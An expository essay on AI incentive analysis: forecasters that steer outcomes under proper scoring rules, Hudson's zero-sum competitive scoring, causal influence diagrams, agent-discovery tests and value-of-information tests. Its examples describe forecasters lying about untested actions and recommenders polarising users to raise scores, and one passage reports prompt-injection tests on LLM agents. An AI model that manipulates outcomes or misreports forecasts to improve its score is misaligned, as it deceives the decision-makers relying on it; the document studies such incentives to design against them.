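In the recommender example, whose figures are invented, there is a kind of positive feedback because polarising posts create users who click on them. Suppose the designers score the recommender only on how well it forecasts clicks. If its forecasts are accurate, its expected squared error comes only from the randomness of the clicks, as with the coin. This error is 0.25 for moderate users shown plain posts and 0.16 for polarised users shown polarising posts, so scoring the recommender only on accuracy rewards it for polarising people.

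### Repairing the scoring rule

For yes-or-no events, if the designer knows a limit on how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build a strictly proper scoring rule whose optimal forecasts are as close to honest as the designer likes. The rule makes the penalty for inaccuracy large compared with what the forecaster could gain by moving the outcome.

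Because the rule has to do this at every probability, the penalty for a given misreport grows exponentially across the range. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for an error near two thirds and a few cents for the same error near one half. An AI system trained this way might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a similar guarantee has this defect. The forecaster also still prefers some fixed points to others. In the bank example, it would gain by choosing either the lowest or the highest of the three, depending on the rule.

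With three or more outcomes, even an impractical rule isn't enough. For any proper rule, the outcome could respond to forecasts in a way that makes every nearly honest forecast score below some dishonest one. The proof picks a direction in which misreporting lowers the forecaster's score only slightly, then constructs a world in which that misreport moves the real probabilities in a different direction that raises the score by more. The unavoidable error shrinks only in proportion to the influence of forecasts. Most questions people would want to ask an oracle have more than two possible answers, so this result largely rules out the scoring rule as a complete solution.

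### A separate forecast for each action

Forecasts usually affect outcomes because someone reads them and acts. Another approach is therefore to have the decision-maker ask for a conditional forecast for each action they might take, such as "if you do this, the chance of that outcome is 20 per cent". Each forecast takes the action as given, so it cannot affect the outcome it predicts by changing which action is chosen.

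Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent risk without extra care and 20 per cent with it. With an ordinary forecast, the best report is exactly 70 per cent, which is just low enough to prevent extra care. Since 90 per cent of these patients then die, the expected squared error is 0.13. Any forecast above 70 per cent triggers extra care, and its expected squared error is at least 0.41 because most of the patients survive.

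Suppose the hospital asks for conditional forecasts instead, and chooses the option with the lower forecast risk of death. An honest forecaster reports a risk of 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. The hospital provides the care, and the forecaster's expected error is 0.16. A dishonest forecaster reports the same risk without care but 95 per cent with it. The hospital then withholds care, so it never tests the false forecast and nobody discovers the lie. The forecaster's expected error falls to 0.09, because an outcome with a 90 per cent chance is easier to forecast than one with a 20 per cent chance.

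Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. A scoring rule is symmetric if it doesn't depend on which outcomes are good or bad. When the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric rule can guarantee that the forecaster does best by being honest about the action taken and letting the decision-maker choose the best one. In their example, the decision-maker wants an outcome that has a 50 per cent chance under one action and 25 per cent under another. Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster expects to score −0.69 if it is honest, and −0.56 if it understates the chance under the better action so that the decision-maker picks the worse one.

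As *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) notes, Othman and Sandholm assume that experts have no direct interest in the decision. The conflict of interest in their case therefore comes entirely from the reward for accuracy. Real experts often do have a direct interest. For instance, an expert in one division of a company may misreport demand for products to steer research money towards that division.

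There are ways around the theorem, but each has a drawback. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarises a result by Chen and colleagues, who restored the forecaster's incentive to be honest. In their method, the decision-maker chooses at random, giving every action some chance, and divides each score by the probability of the action taken. If the hospital withheld care 1 per cent of the time, it would multiply the forecaster's score in those cases by 100. The rarity of the action and the size of the multiplier cancel out, so the forecaster can't gain by making an action more or less likely.

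The hospital would then have to withhold care from some patients it expects to save. Making this very rare doesn't fully solve the problem. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains that small probabilities make the rewards highly variable and expose the decision-maker to large losses. Hudson adds that a machine learning system would need an enormous amount of training data to learn from actions that almost never occur.

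Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed paying the expert in proportion to how good the result is for the decision-maker. This gives the expert a reason to recommend the best action, but the decision-maker has to define a measure of what is good. The system is then effectively a decision system, and its designers have to specify human values, a problem they may have hoped to avoid by building a forecaster.

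### Forecasters in competition

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each relative to the others. A forecaster's score is its ordinary strictly proper score minus the average score of its competitors. These scores sum to zero, so one forecaster can gain only if another loses.

Suppose forecasters A and B both correctly tell the hospital that the risk without extra care is 90 per cent. The hospital judges each option by its most favourable forecast. A's score is B's expected squared error minus A's own.

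| Forecast risk with extra care | Hospital's choice | A's error | B's error | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 20% | Extra care | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| A reports 95%, B reports 20% | Extra care | 0.72 | 0.16 | −0.56 |
| Both report 95% | No extra care | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

When both forecasters are honest, A can't gain by lying. B's honest forecast is enough to get the hospital to provide care, and A's false forecast then scores worse than B's. Even if A could get the hospital to withhold care, both forecasters would benefit equally from the more predictable outcome, so A would gain no advantage over B. If both forecasters lie, either one could switch to the truth, get the hospital to provide care and beat the other by 0.56. Joint lying is therefore not an equilibrium, since in an equilibrium no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report.

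Hudson proves that this works in general. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best action and all the forecasts for that action are honest. With exactly two forecasters, the decision-maker can average their forecasts instead of relying on the more favourable one, provided its preferences satisfy a standard condition of expected-utility theory. Hudson also shows that the only symmetric rules that can achieve the result are zero-sum rules of this form. This kind of honesty is therefore unlikely to arise by accident, and developers would have to build it in.

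The guarantee is weaker for actions that the decision-maker doesn't take, since forecasters gain nothing by being honest about them. If the decision-maker needs those forecasts too, it can randomise among the actions it finds acceptable, which makes honesty about all of them strictly best for the forecasters. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this never requires the decision-maker to risk a terrible action.

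For conditional forecasts to remove steering, the actions must also be described in enough detail. Hudson imagines a diner who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. A forecast that the diner won't enjoy the meal might lead them to order something cheap, which makes the forecast more likely to come true. Describing the actions in more detail reduces this influence. Hudson shows that the decision-maker can search a long list of actions by repeatedly splitting it in half, so a thousand actions need only about ten comparisons.

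The strongest assumption is that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose that B knows nothing and always reports 50 per cent, and that the hospital averages the two forecasts. B's expected squared error is then 0.25 whatever the hospital does. If A is honest, the hospital provides extra care, and A beats B by 0.09. If A instead reports a 95 per cent risk with care, the average forecast is 72.5 per cent with care and 70 per cent without it. The hospital then withholds care, and A beats B by 0.16. A again gains by steering because B no longer benefits equally when the outcome is more predictable. Hudson treats differences in information as an open problem, but a less serious one when both forecasts come from the same model.

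The scheme also assumes that forecasters influence the world only through their forecasts. A forecaster that could act in other ways might beat its competitors by making its own forecast come true.

Hudson tested the idea in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker usually chose actions with high forecast value, and Hudson deliberately let training reward the models for influencing this choice. Without competition, the models became very accurate about the chosen action because they steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When models competed under zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy kept rising, and the decision-maker did better.

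In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Making a model compete against an exact copy of itself reduced steering about as much as removing the reward for influence. The best results came from using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, to produce two slightly different forecasts from the same model and making them compete. This suggests that the method can still work when forecasters disagree slightly. The test was small, with no human decision-makers and no large differences in what the forecasters knew.

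### When training would produce a forecaster that steers

An incentive to steer matters less if training never leads a system to act on it. In the most common kind of training, the system makes a forecast, observes the outcome and adjusts itself so that it would have scored better on that outcome. As with retraining in the coin example, this adjustment follows the term in the slope formula that pulls the forecast towards the truth and ignores the term for influence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, such training leads to fixed points instead of performative optima.

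This makes the forecaster honest, but it may still cause harm. In the bank example, training moves forecasts that start below 60 per cent towards 10 per cent, and those that start above 60 per cent towards 90 per cent. A system that starts at 65 per cent could help cause a bank run without gaining from it. Hudson's hospital example has no fixed point with ordinary forecasts, so the forecast would keep crossing the 70 per cent threshold.

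Other training methods do take account of influence. In reinforcement learning, each forecast's score reflects the outcome that the forecast helped to produce, so the method favours forecasts that raise their score by steering the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues reach the same conclusion about automated searches that keep the training setting with the highest total score. In a small set of simulations by Tsoy and colleagues, reinforcement learners that didn't know how strongly outcomes responded to forecasts soon discovered the response and settled near the performative optimum.

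Some people have argued that pure prediction training could have the same effect. The online essay *Predictors as Agents* describes a hypothetical powerful system that forecasts events in the laboratory where it runs. Two colleagues, Alice and Bob, distrust each other, and Bob consults the forecasts. If the system forecasts that Alice will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she does. If it forecasts that she will support him, he makes peace with her and she does. Both forecasts are fixed points, and the essay argues that the system would choose the one whose outcome was easier to predict.

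Its author later concluded that this was wrong. Suppose the system produces the first forecast 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent of the time. The events it learns from then occur in the same proportions, so training gives the system no incentive to change them, even if the second outcome is easier to predict. The system just gets better at describing each outcome. The proportions might drift towards whatever is simple for the learning method, but the system would not be searching for the future with the best score.

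The correction is convincing for a system that training only adjusts to match its data. It doesn't cover a system that has learned to compare possible forecasts by their expected score before choosing one. Hudson describes four routes to steering, and this is the first. Another is selection between systems, as when population-based training replaces worse-scoring models with better ones, or when customers in a market keep the most accurate forecaster. The other two are future training methods that don't rely on gradual adjustment, and systems that learn from historical data but generalise badly once their forecasts begin to affect events.

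The last route is the hardest to assess. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a system trained only on historical data might never learn to consider its own influence. It would then look for forecasts that match its model of the world and settle on a fixed point. Hudson thinks the same kind of training could produce a system that steers. Neither paper resolves this disagreement by experiment, because Hudson's models learned to steer only after training explicitly rewarded them for it.

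For an existing forecaster, it is easier to check whether anyone selected it based on its results after its forecasts were published. A company might train several models on fixed historical data, deploy them all and keep the one with the lowest error. Training on fixed data doesn't reward steering, but the company's choice still favours any model that happened to make its customers more predictable.

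## Drawing the causal influence diagram

Oesterheld and colleagues could calculate how much a forecaster gains by steering because they assumed a formula for how people respond to forecasts. Analysts of a recommender rarely have such a formula, but they may still know that posts can change opinions and that opinions can affect clicks. That is enough to draw a causal influence diagram (CID), a causal graph that marks some nodes as the system's decisions and others as utilities, the quantities that make up its score.

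An analyst can draw one in five steps, shown here for the recommender from Everitt and colleagues.

1. Name the decision. The recommender chooses which posts to show.
2. Name as the utility whatever training in fact optimises. Here it is clicks, even if the designers would prefer satisfied users.
3. List what the system observes before it decides. The recommender has a model of the user's opinions, but it can't observe the opinions themselves.
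4. Add the variables that the decision might affect, especially those that people care about. Here these are the user's opinions after seeing the posts.
5. Draw an arrow for each direct causal effect. An arrow into the decision means that the system has that information when it decides.

The recommender's diagram has five nodes and six arrows.

| From | To | Reason for the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Model of the user | The model is an estimate of these opinions |
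| Original opinions | Influenced opinions | People keep much of what they already believed |
| Model of the user | Posts | The recommender consults the model before choosing |
| Posts | Influenced opinions | Reading posts can change a person's mind |
| Posts | Clicks | Some posts attract more clicks whatever the reader thinks |
| Influenced opinions | Clicks | People click on what interests them |

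Opinions appear twice because a causal graph can't contain loops. Posts change opinions and opinions shape later posts, so the analyst has to use one node for opinions before the posts and another for opinions after them.

A missing arrow is also an assumption, and a stronger one than an arrow, because it rules out a direct effect that an arrow would only allow. This diagram, for instance, has no arrow from original opinions to clicks, so it assumes that a user's original opinions affect clicks only through the posts and the user's later opinions. An analyst who is unsure about an effect should usually include the arrow. The diagram may then suggest an incentive that doesn't exist, but that is a safer error than hiding a real one.

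### From advising people to predicting systems

Influence diagrams are older than the concern about AI incentives. Everitt and colleagues (2019) trace them to Ronald Howard and James Matheson, who in 1984 described how to model decision problems using graphs with special nodes for decisions and utilities. A company deciding whether to launch a product could draw its options, the uncertain events and the profit, then work out the best choice. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch later extended the diagrams to several decision-makers.

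*Agent Incentives* reverses this use. Everitt and colleagues assume that training will find a policy that scores well, and they use the diagram to predict what that policy would do, rather than to calculate what a decision-maker should do. The prediction may not hold for a badly trained system. Alan Jern and Charles Kemp in 2011, and Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues in 2015, had already used influence diagrams to describe behaviour, drawing them with causal arrows to model human decisions.

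### The formal definitions

Everitt and colleagues define a CID as a directed graph G without cycles and with three types of node: decision nodes D, utility nodes U, and structure nodes X, which are all the others. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. Everitt and colleagues allowed such arrows in the 2019 version because they found that forbidding them made some models awkward, including models of systems that collect rewards over many steps.

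A CID specifies what can affect what, but not by how much. A structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim") adds the missing detail. It has four parts, ⟨G, E, F, P⟩:

- G is a CID in which every variable has finitely many possible values and the utilities are real numbers.
- E contains one outside variable for each node, to represent everything the diagram leaves out.
- F contains a function for each node except the decision. The function gives the node's value from the nodes with arrows into it and from its outside variable.
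- P gives the probabilities of the outside variables, which must be independent of one another.

The decision has no function until the system chooses one, called the policy, which may use a random number as well as what the system observes. Adding a policy to a SCIM produces an ordinary causal model, from which an analyst can calculate the expected total utility. An optimal policy maximizes this expected total. A. P. Dawid proposed a model of this kind in 2002, called a "functional influence diagram".

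The invented recommender is a small SCIM. All its users start as moderates, so the analyst can leave out original opinions and the model of the user. The function for opinion returns "polarised" after polarising posts and "moderate" after plain ones. Suppose each user draws a whole number from 1 to 10, with equal chances, and clicks if the number is at most ten times the click rate for that post and opinion. The expected utility is 0.5 with plain posts and 0.8 with polarising ones, as before.

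With functions, an analyst can also ask what the same user would have done in other circumstances. For example, a user who draws 7 clicks after seeing polarising posts and becoming polarised, because the limit is then 8. She would not have clicked on plain posts, where the limit is 5, or on polarising posts if they had somehow left her moderate, where it is 4. Her click therefore depended on the change in her opinion. Click rates alone can't show this for an individual, and some definitions of incentives depend on such comparisons.

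The independence condition affects which nodes the analyst includes in the diagram. If a news story could both change people's opinions and make them click more, the outside variables for the opinion and click nodes would not be independent. The analyst would have to add the news story as a node, with arrows to both.

A CID does not specify the functions, so it can only show which incentives are possible. A diagram admits an incentive if at least one SCIM built on it has that incentive.

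### Why every arrow must be causal

The arrows in traditional influence diagrams generally need not be causal. Some researchers required them to be, but only for variables that the decision affects. That requirement is enough for giving advice, since an adviser needs only the probability of each result under each policy. Two diagrams that agree on those probabilities will recommend the same decision.

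Two diagrams that meet the older, weaker standard can still imply different incentives, as Everitt and colleagues show with two pairs of diagrams. In one diagram of the first pair, a decision affects a variable X, which in turn affects the utility. The other leaves out the arrow from X to the utility. Both give the same probabilities under every policy, but only the diagram with the arrow admits an incentive to control X.

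The two invented recommenders compared earlier produce the same data, but only the first one's diagram has an arrow from opinions to clicks.

The diagrams in the second pair differ in the direction of one arrow. Suppose Y is a coin flip, X is an exact copy of it, and the system observes X before deciding. The alternative diagram makes X the coin flip and Y the copy. The probabilities are again identical. Forcing Y to take a different value changes what the system observes in the true diagram, and so may change its decision, but it changes nothing else in the reversed diagram. Only the true diagram admits a response incentive on Y, which is present if every optimal policy changes its decision when Y is changed.

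An analyst can't simply fit a diagram to data. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of causal models generally, but point out that many arrows follow from the design of the system. Engineers know what the recommender observes and how they score it. The arrows that describe people are harder to justify. The experiment on X, for example, supports an arrow from the feed to opinions but not one from opinions to engagement.

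### What counts as the agent

So far the recommender has been the obvious decision-maker. In other systems, it's less clear which part makes the decisions, or whether any part does. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test in *Discovering Agents*: an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way.

A firm that sets prices to maximise profit passes the test, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe fails the test, because even if it is the perfect size for reducing the flow, it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

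Thermostats are a borderline case. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would behave as before, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the agent is the training process. The policy is frozen once training ends, so it will not adapt if the effects of its actions change, whereas retraining in the changed world would produce a different policy. To find out whether a recommender's policy depends on how users' opinions respond, an analyst would therefore have to ask what a newly trained recommender would do, because watching the old one for a few days after users change would reveal very little.

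This use of the word "agent" is odd, since people interact with the deployed recommender, but it fits incentive analysis because the incentives come from the score and the world in which training happened. A frozen policy can keep polarising users long after this stops producing clicks.

### Testing for agents by experiment

Kenton and colleagues make the test precise by adding a second layer to the graph. Each ordinary variable gets a mechanism node, which represents the rule that determines how the variable depends on its causes. For a decision, that rule is the policy. In the resulting graph, called a mechanised causal graph, arrows can run from one mechanism to another.

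In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse scores 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise.

| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Expected score from choosing right | Expected score from choosing left | Best choice |
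|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |

Changing either probability changes the best policy. The mechanised graph therefore has one arrow to the mouse's policy from the mechanism for its position (the ice) and another from the mechanism for its score (the location of the cheese).

The mouse has to be able to learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine placing it in the squares repeatedly. A change to a mechanism applies in every round, so the mouse can adapt to it. If an experimenter instead moves the mouse by hand in a single round, after it has finished learning, its position changes but its policy does not.

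A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from the means to it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse will stop adapting to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means. The mouse's policy responds to the mechanism for the score even when nothing depends on the score, so the score is a utility. Kenton and colleagues call this kind of arrow, from the score's mechanism to the mouse's policy, terminal. A terminal arrow must also disappear when the decision no longer affects anything, since the mouse would then have no reason to adapt.

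They turn these experiments into three algorithms. The first builds the mechanised graph by holding all but two variables fixed, varying one and checking whether the other responds. It then works out which arrows are terminal. The second converts the mechanised graph into a diagram with decisions and utilities, labelling a variable a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism and a utility if one leaves it. The third converts a diagram of this kind into a mechanised graph.

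Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms together recover the correct diagram, but only under demanding assumptions. The agents must respond optimally to every change and break ties consistently. The experimenter must also be able to replace any mechanism with any rule. For a recommender, this would include making users' opinions immune to what they read and then retraining the system. A company could do this in a simulator, but with real users it can only be a thought experiment. The thought experiment is still useful because it helps the analyst see what they are claiming when they draw each node.

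### When the system decides more than once

The tests in *Agent Incentives* cover diagrams with one decision. Everitt and colleagues say this is enough for ordinary supervised learning, bandit problems, and choosing a whole policy in an environment with many steps. An analyst can also reduce several decisions to one by assuming fixed policies for the later decisions, which then become ordinary variables.

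The drawback is that the result depends on the assumed policies. Suppose the hypothetical recommender chooses posts on three successive days, and users who become polarised stay polarised. The table shows the total expected clicks per user.

| Assumed policy for days two and three | Plain posts on day one | Polarising posts on day one |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Polarising | 2.1 | 2.4 |

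If the analyst assumes plain posts on later days, the recommender does best to leave the user's opinions alone on day one, but if the analyst assumes polarising posts, it does best to polarise the user immediately. Treating the whole three-day policy as one decision removes the need for this assumption and gives a best total of 2.4. But every post then follows from the same choice, so the analyst can't tell on which day it helps to change an opinion.

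*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) offers a way to build models with many decisions by combining smaller models. Its structural causal decision model resembles a SCIM, but it can also limit which decisions are possible, for example so that a consumer can't spend more money than she has. Some of its starting variables can also have neither a function nor probabilities, and one model can attach to another at these variables.

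The variables that two models share form a bridge. In a simple economic example, a consumer decides how much to spend now and how much to save for later. Her savings are the bridge, because nothing else about the first period matters in the second. If she gets used to a high standard of living, so that the same spending satisfies her less, the bridge must also include her earlier spending.

An analyst can solve the second model first and use the result to solve the first model if the bridge provides no further information about the later utility once the later decisions and everything observed before them are known. Suppose each model has 1,000 policies and the bridge has 10 values. Searching every combination of policies would mean checking 1,000,000 cases, while solving the second model first takes about 11,000.

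A recommender may not satisfy this condition. One day affects the next partly through the user's opinions. If the recommender could observe them directly, the analyst could solve the last day first. In practice it has only an estimate, and the real opinions affect tomorrow's clicks in ways the estimate doesn't capture. The best way to interpret tomorrow's estimate may depend on today's policy, so the analyst may have to solve both days together.

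Benthall and Lujan call a model repeated over time a structural causal decision process. The modeller has to draw the system's memory explicitly. Standard analyses of partly observed environments usually assume that a decision-maker combines all its past observations into up-to-date beliefs. Here the modeller can instead give it one bit of memory, or penalise it for remembering accurately, much as a firm has to pay for data storage. This would help an analyst avoid assuming that a recommender keeps a user history when it doesn't. So far, though, the framework covers only one agent, and it is designed to find good policies rather than to test for incentives.

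### When there is more than one agent

Other people also adapt to a recommender. In Clementson's account, for example, some change what they post to suit the ranking. These people are agents by the test of Kenton and colleagues, and treating their posts as an ordinary variable would hide that changing the ranking also changes their policies.

A causal game is a CID in which each decision and each utility belongs to a particular agent. It can represent the recommender and the people who post as separate decision-makers with different aims. The best policy for each agent then depends on what the others do, so the analyst has to look for equilibria, of which there may be several, instead of a single optimal policy. The definitions of incentives for one agent also don't carry over directly, and Kenton and colleagues leave a version for several agents to future work.

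A single piece of software can also contain more than one agent. In actor-critic learning, a critic component predicts the reward for each possible action, and an actor component uses those predictions to choose an action. The action changes the state of the environment, which determines the reward. In a one-step version, the actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, while the critic's utility increases as its estimate gets closer to the actual reward.

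The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that an apparently reasonable diagram of this system can be misleading. If only the critic counts as an agent, the analysis finds no incentive to influence the environment or the reward, even though the system as a whole tries to influence both. Kenton and colleagues' algorithms identify two agents, so the single-agent tests don't apply. Merging the actor and the critic into one agent with a single decision gives a less detailed but still accurate diagram that shows the expected incentives.

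Their algorithms make errors with some other groups of agents. In an assistance game, a robot helps a person whose preferences it can't observe, and both have the same utility. The second algorithm treats the robot and the person as a single agent. It also misses an agent whose decision can affect its own utility only by changing another agent's policy. In both cases, Kenton and colleagues think the mechanised graph is right and the error comes from converting it.

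### Mistakes that change the answer

The easiest mistake is to use the designers' goal as the utility. Suppose a recommender is trained on clicks, but an analyst makes user satisfaction the utility and treats clicks as a step towards it. If this were correct, then once clicks no longer led to satisfaction, a retrained recommender would stop responding to changes in what attracts clicks. It would actually keep responding, which reveals the error.

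An analyst can also mistake something the system learns in training for something it observes. Eric Langlois and Everitt studied systems whose actions a human can override. They drew the policy as an ordinary decision, with an arrow to it from the override rule. Kenton and colleagues argue that a reader could take this to mean that the system knows whether the human will override it when it acts. The system observes only the state of the environment, and the override rule shapes its policy through training. Kenton and colleagues therefore put the policy and the override rule among the mechanisms.

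Leaving out a variable can change how the others are labeled. If the analyst omits the true utility, the algorithms will label its direct causes as utilities. Without clicks in the diagram, for example, changing opinions would look like the recommender's goal rather than a means to clicks. If the analyst omits opinions instead, only an arrow from posts to clicks remains, and no test can find an incentive to influence opinions.

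Vague or overlapping variables also cause problems. Kenton and colleagues advise that it should be clear how to measure and set each variable, that its possible values should cover every case without overlapping, and that no value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another. A diagram with separate yes-or-no nodes for "moderate" and "polarised" breaks the last rule, because the two nodes can't both be "yes". A single node with the values "moderate" and "polarised" would fix this.

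The hardest error to see is overlooking a connection between mechanisms, because an ordinary CID doesn't show mechanisms. For example, a company might train its model of users on past clicks, so the way users respond to posts affects how the system calculates its score. Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysts can trust the graphical tests only if no mechanism except a policy depends on another mechanism. They use this condition to find a flaw in a proposed redesign of the recommender.

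### Diagrams drawn by language models

Drawing a diagram by hand for every task would be slow, but language models can now draw them. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has a model draw a CID for a task, read it as text before each action, and revise it as new information arrives. The model builds the diagram with functions that add nodes and arrows, and a checking program looks for loops, disconnected parts and similar faults.

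In one test of the method on models from 2024, agents were asked to run or write risky code. An agent using GPT-4o refused in 18 per cent of cases with a basic prompt, 31 per cent with a prompt that stressed safety, and 47 per cent with a diagram.

Revising the diagram mattered most when the danger appeared during the task. In one case, a user asked the agent to follow a friend's suggestion in a text message, and the earlier messages showed that the two were planning a theft. On high-risk phone tasks like this one, the GPT-4o agent refused 80 per cent of the time when it could revise its diagram and 37 per cent when it could not. It also completed more of the harmless tasks when it could revise the diagram, 60 per cent compared with 49.

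These gains are substantial, but it isn't clear how much of them comes from the causal structure. The method uses roughly three times as much computation per action, and the extra reasoning may account for some of the benefit.

The diagrams are also meant to guide the agent's behaviour, whereas those in incentive analysis are used to predict its incentives. Hahm and colleagues tell the model to include utilities for safety, such as avoiding illegal actions. The agent ought to respect these goals whether or not its training rewarded them, so a diagram that includes them can't be used to predict its incentives.

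The checking program also cannot verify that an arrow is correct. When Hahm and colleagues hid malicious instructions in messages and posts that the agent would read, GPT-4o resisted 7 of 10 attacks with a diagram and 1 of 10 with only a safety prompt. With diagrams, Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted one attack and Qwen2.5-72B resisted three, and both sometimes added incorrect nodes to their own diagrams in response to the attack.

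## Finding what the system has reason to use and respond to

An analyst can test a diagram for incentives, and two of the tests concern information. One looks for variables that would help the system score better if it observed them before deciding, and the other looks for variables whose changes would alter its decision. The two tests can identify different variables, as Everitt and colleagues show with a university that forecasts its applicants' grades.

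The university wants accurate forecasts that don't treat applicants differently because of race or gender. Its predictor observes each applicant's gender and high school. In the diagram, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and their education affects their university grade. Gender has an arrow only to the forecast. The utility is accuracy, which depends on the forecast and the grade.

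The figures in this example are invented. Two schools of equal size have students who average 70 and 80 at university. The students belong to two equally large racial groups, A and B. The school with the lower average takes 80 per cent of group A, and the other takes 80 per cent of group B. Within each school, university grades have a variance of 100 and don't depend on race or gender. The predictor's score is its negative squared error.

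| What the predictor observes besides gender | Best forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| School | 70 or 80 | 100 |
| School and race | 70 or 80 | 100 |
| Race | 72 or 78 | 116 |
| Neither | 75 | 125 |

If the system doesn't observe the school, its best forecast is 75 for everyone. This is 5 points from either school's average, which adds 25 to the squared error. Observing race instead of school would remove 9 of that 25.

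### What it is worth to know a variable

The value of information of a variable X, a concept that Ronald Howard introduced in 1966, is

V\*(with an arrow from X to the decision) − V\*(without that arrow),

where V\* is the highest expected utility that any policy can achieve. X can't be something the decision affects, because the added arrow would then create a loop.

In this example, school has a value of information of 25. Race has a value of 9 if the predictor can't observe the school, and 0 if it can. A variable can have value even if the system can't observe it. The calorie recommender described earlier would benefit from knowing a user's physical activity, although it only has a step count. Everitt and colleagues add an estimate of walking distance to that example. The estimate is calculated from the step count alone, so it has no value to a system that already has that count.

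An analyst without figures can still ask whether a variable could carry any information about the utility beyond what the system already observes. The standard method is called d-separation. It traces paths through the diagram, in either direction along the arrows, and checks three patterns:

- **Chain (A → B → C).** A carries information about C unless B is known. For example, a student's school is a clue to their grade, but it adds nothing if the predictor already knows the quality of their education.
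- **Fork (A ← B → C).** A and C carry information about each other unless their common cause, B, is known. In the recommender's diagram, the model of the user is a clue to the user's later opinions because both depend on the original opinions.
- **Collider (A → B ← C).** Here the rule is reversed, and A and C are linked only if B, or something B affects, is known. In the house alarm example, someone who hears the alarm and then learns of an earthquake has less reason to suspect a burglar.

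A path is active if none of these patterns blocks it. Two variables are d-connected if at least one active path joins them, and d-separated otherwise. D-separated variables are independent given what is known, whatever functions and probabilities the analyst chooses, while d-connected variables are dependent under at least one such choice.

The test for value of information then has four steps:

1. Add an arrow from the variable to the decision, if there isn't one already.
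2. Find the utilities that the decision can affect.
3. Treat the decision and all its other observations as known.
4. Look for an active path from the variable to one of those utilities.

The diagram admits value of information for the variable if and only if there is such a path.

For school, the path through education and grade to accuracy is active because the predictor observes neither education nor grade. Race affects the grade only through school, so its path is blocked unless the school is hidden. Gender's only arrow goes to the forecast, which is a collider between gender and school. Step 3 treats the forecast as known, which opens the path from gender to school, but the path is then blocked at school because school is also known.

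The collider rule matters because some observations are useful only in combination. Suppose a system has to guess the result of a hidden coin flip. Observing only whether that coin matches a second coin doesn't help. If the system could also observe the second coin, it could work out the first, and its chance of being right would rise from 0.5 to 1. Observing the second coin is therefore valuable, even though that coin doesn't affect the first and on its own reveals nothing about it.

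The test is sound, meaning a variable with no active path has no value of information in any SCIM built on the diagram. It is also complete, meaning a variable with an active path has value in at least one such SCIM, so no other sound test based only on the diagram could rule out more variables. But an active path doesn't guarantee value in the actual case. If students from both schools averaged 75, the diagram would be the same, but the school would have no value to the predictor.

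Soundness was already known, and Everitt and colleagues believe they gave the first correct proof of completeness. Completeness is hard to prove because a variable can be d-connected to the utility without being useful. For instance, it might raise the score of every option equally, so knowing it wouldn't change the best choice. Nielsen and Jensen overlooked this problem in their 1999 attempt. The later proof solves it by constructing, for any diagram that passes the test, a puzzle like the one with the coins.

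### What changes the decision

When the predictor already observes an applicant's school, adding race as an input wouldn't improve its forecasts, but race still affects them through school. The test for response incentives is designed to detect this indirect effect.

The analyst first removes the arrow into the decision from every observation that fails the test for value of information. The resulting diagram is called the minimal reduction. For the grade predictor, this step removes the arrow from gender and keeps the one from school.

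A policy responds to a variable X if setting X to some value x changes the decision in at least one case. In symbols, D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε) for some ε, where ε gives the values of all the outside variables. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The policy stays fixed when X changes, so the question is what the trained predictor would forecast for a student whose race had been different, not what a predictor retrained in a different society would forecast.

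A diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision. Race has such a path through school, but gender has none.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) states the same test as three conditions. X must affect something the system observes, the decision must affect a utility, and that observation must be d-connected to that utility given the decision and the other observations.

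To show that the test is sound, we can take any optimal policy and replace each useless observation with a fixed value. These observations carry no extra information about the utility, so the new policy scores just as well. If the minimal reduction has no path from X to the decision, changes in X can't affect this new policy, so at least one optimal policy ignores X. Other optimal policies may still respond to X. For example, a system with two equally good options could choose between them based on an applicant's gender and still be optimal.

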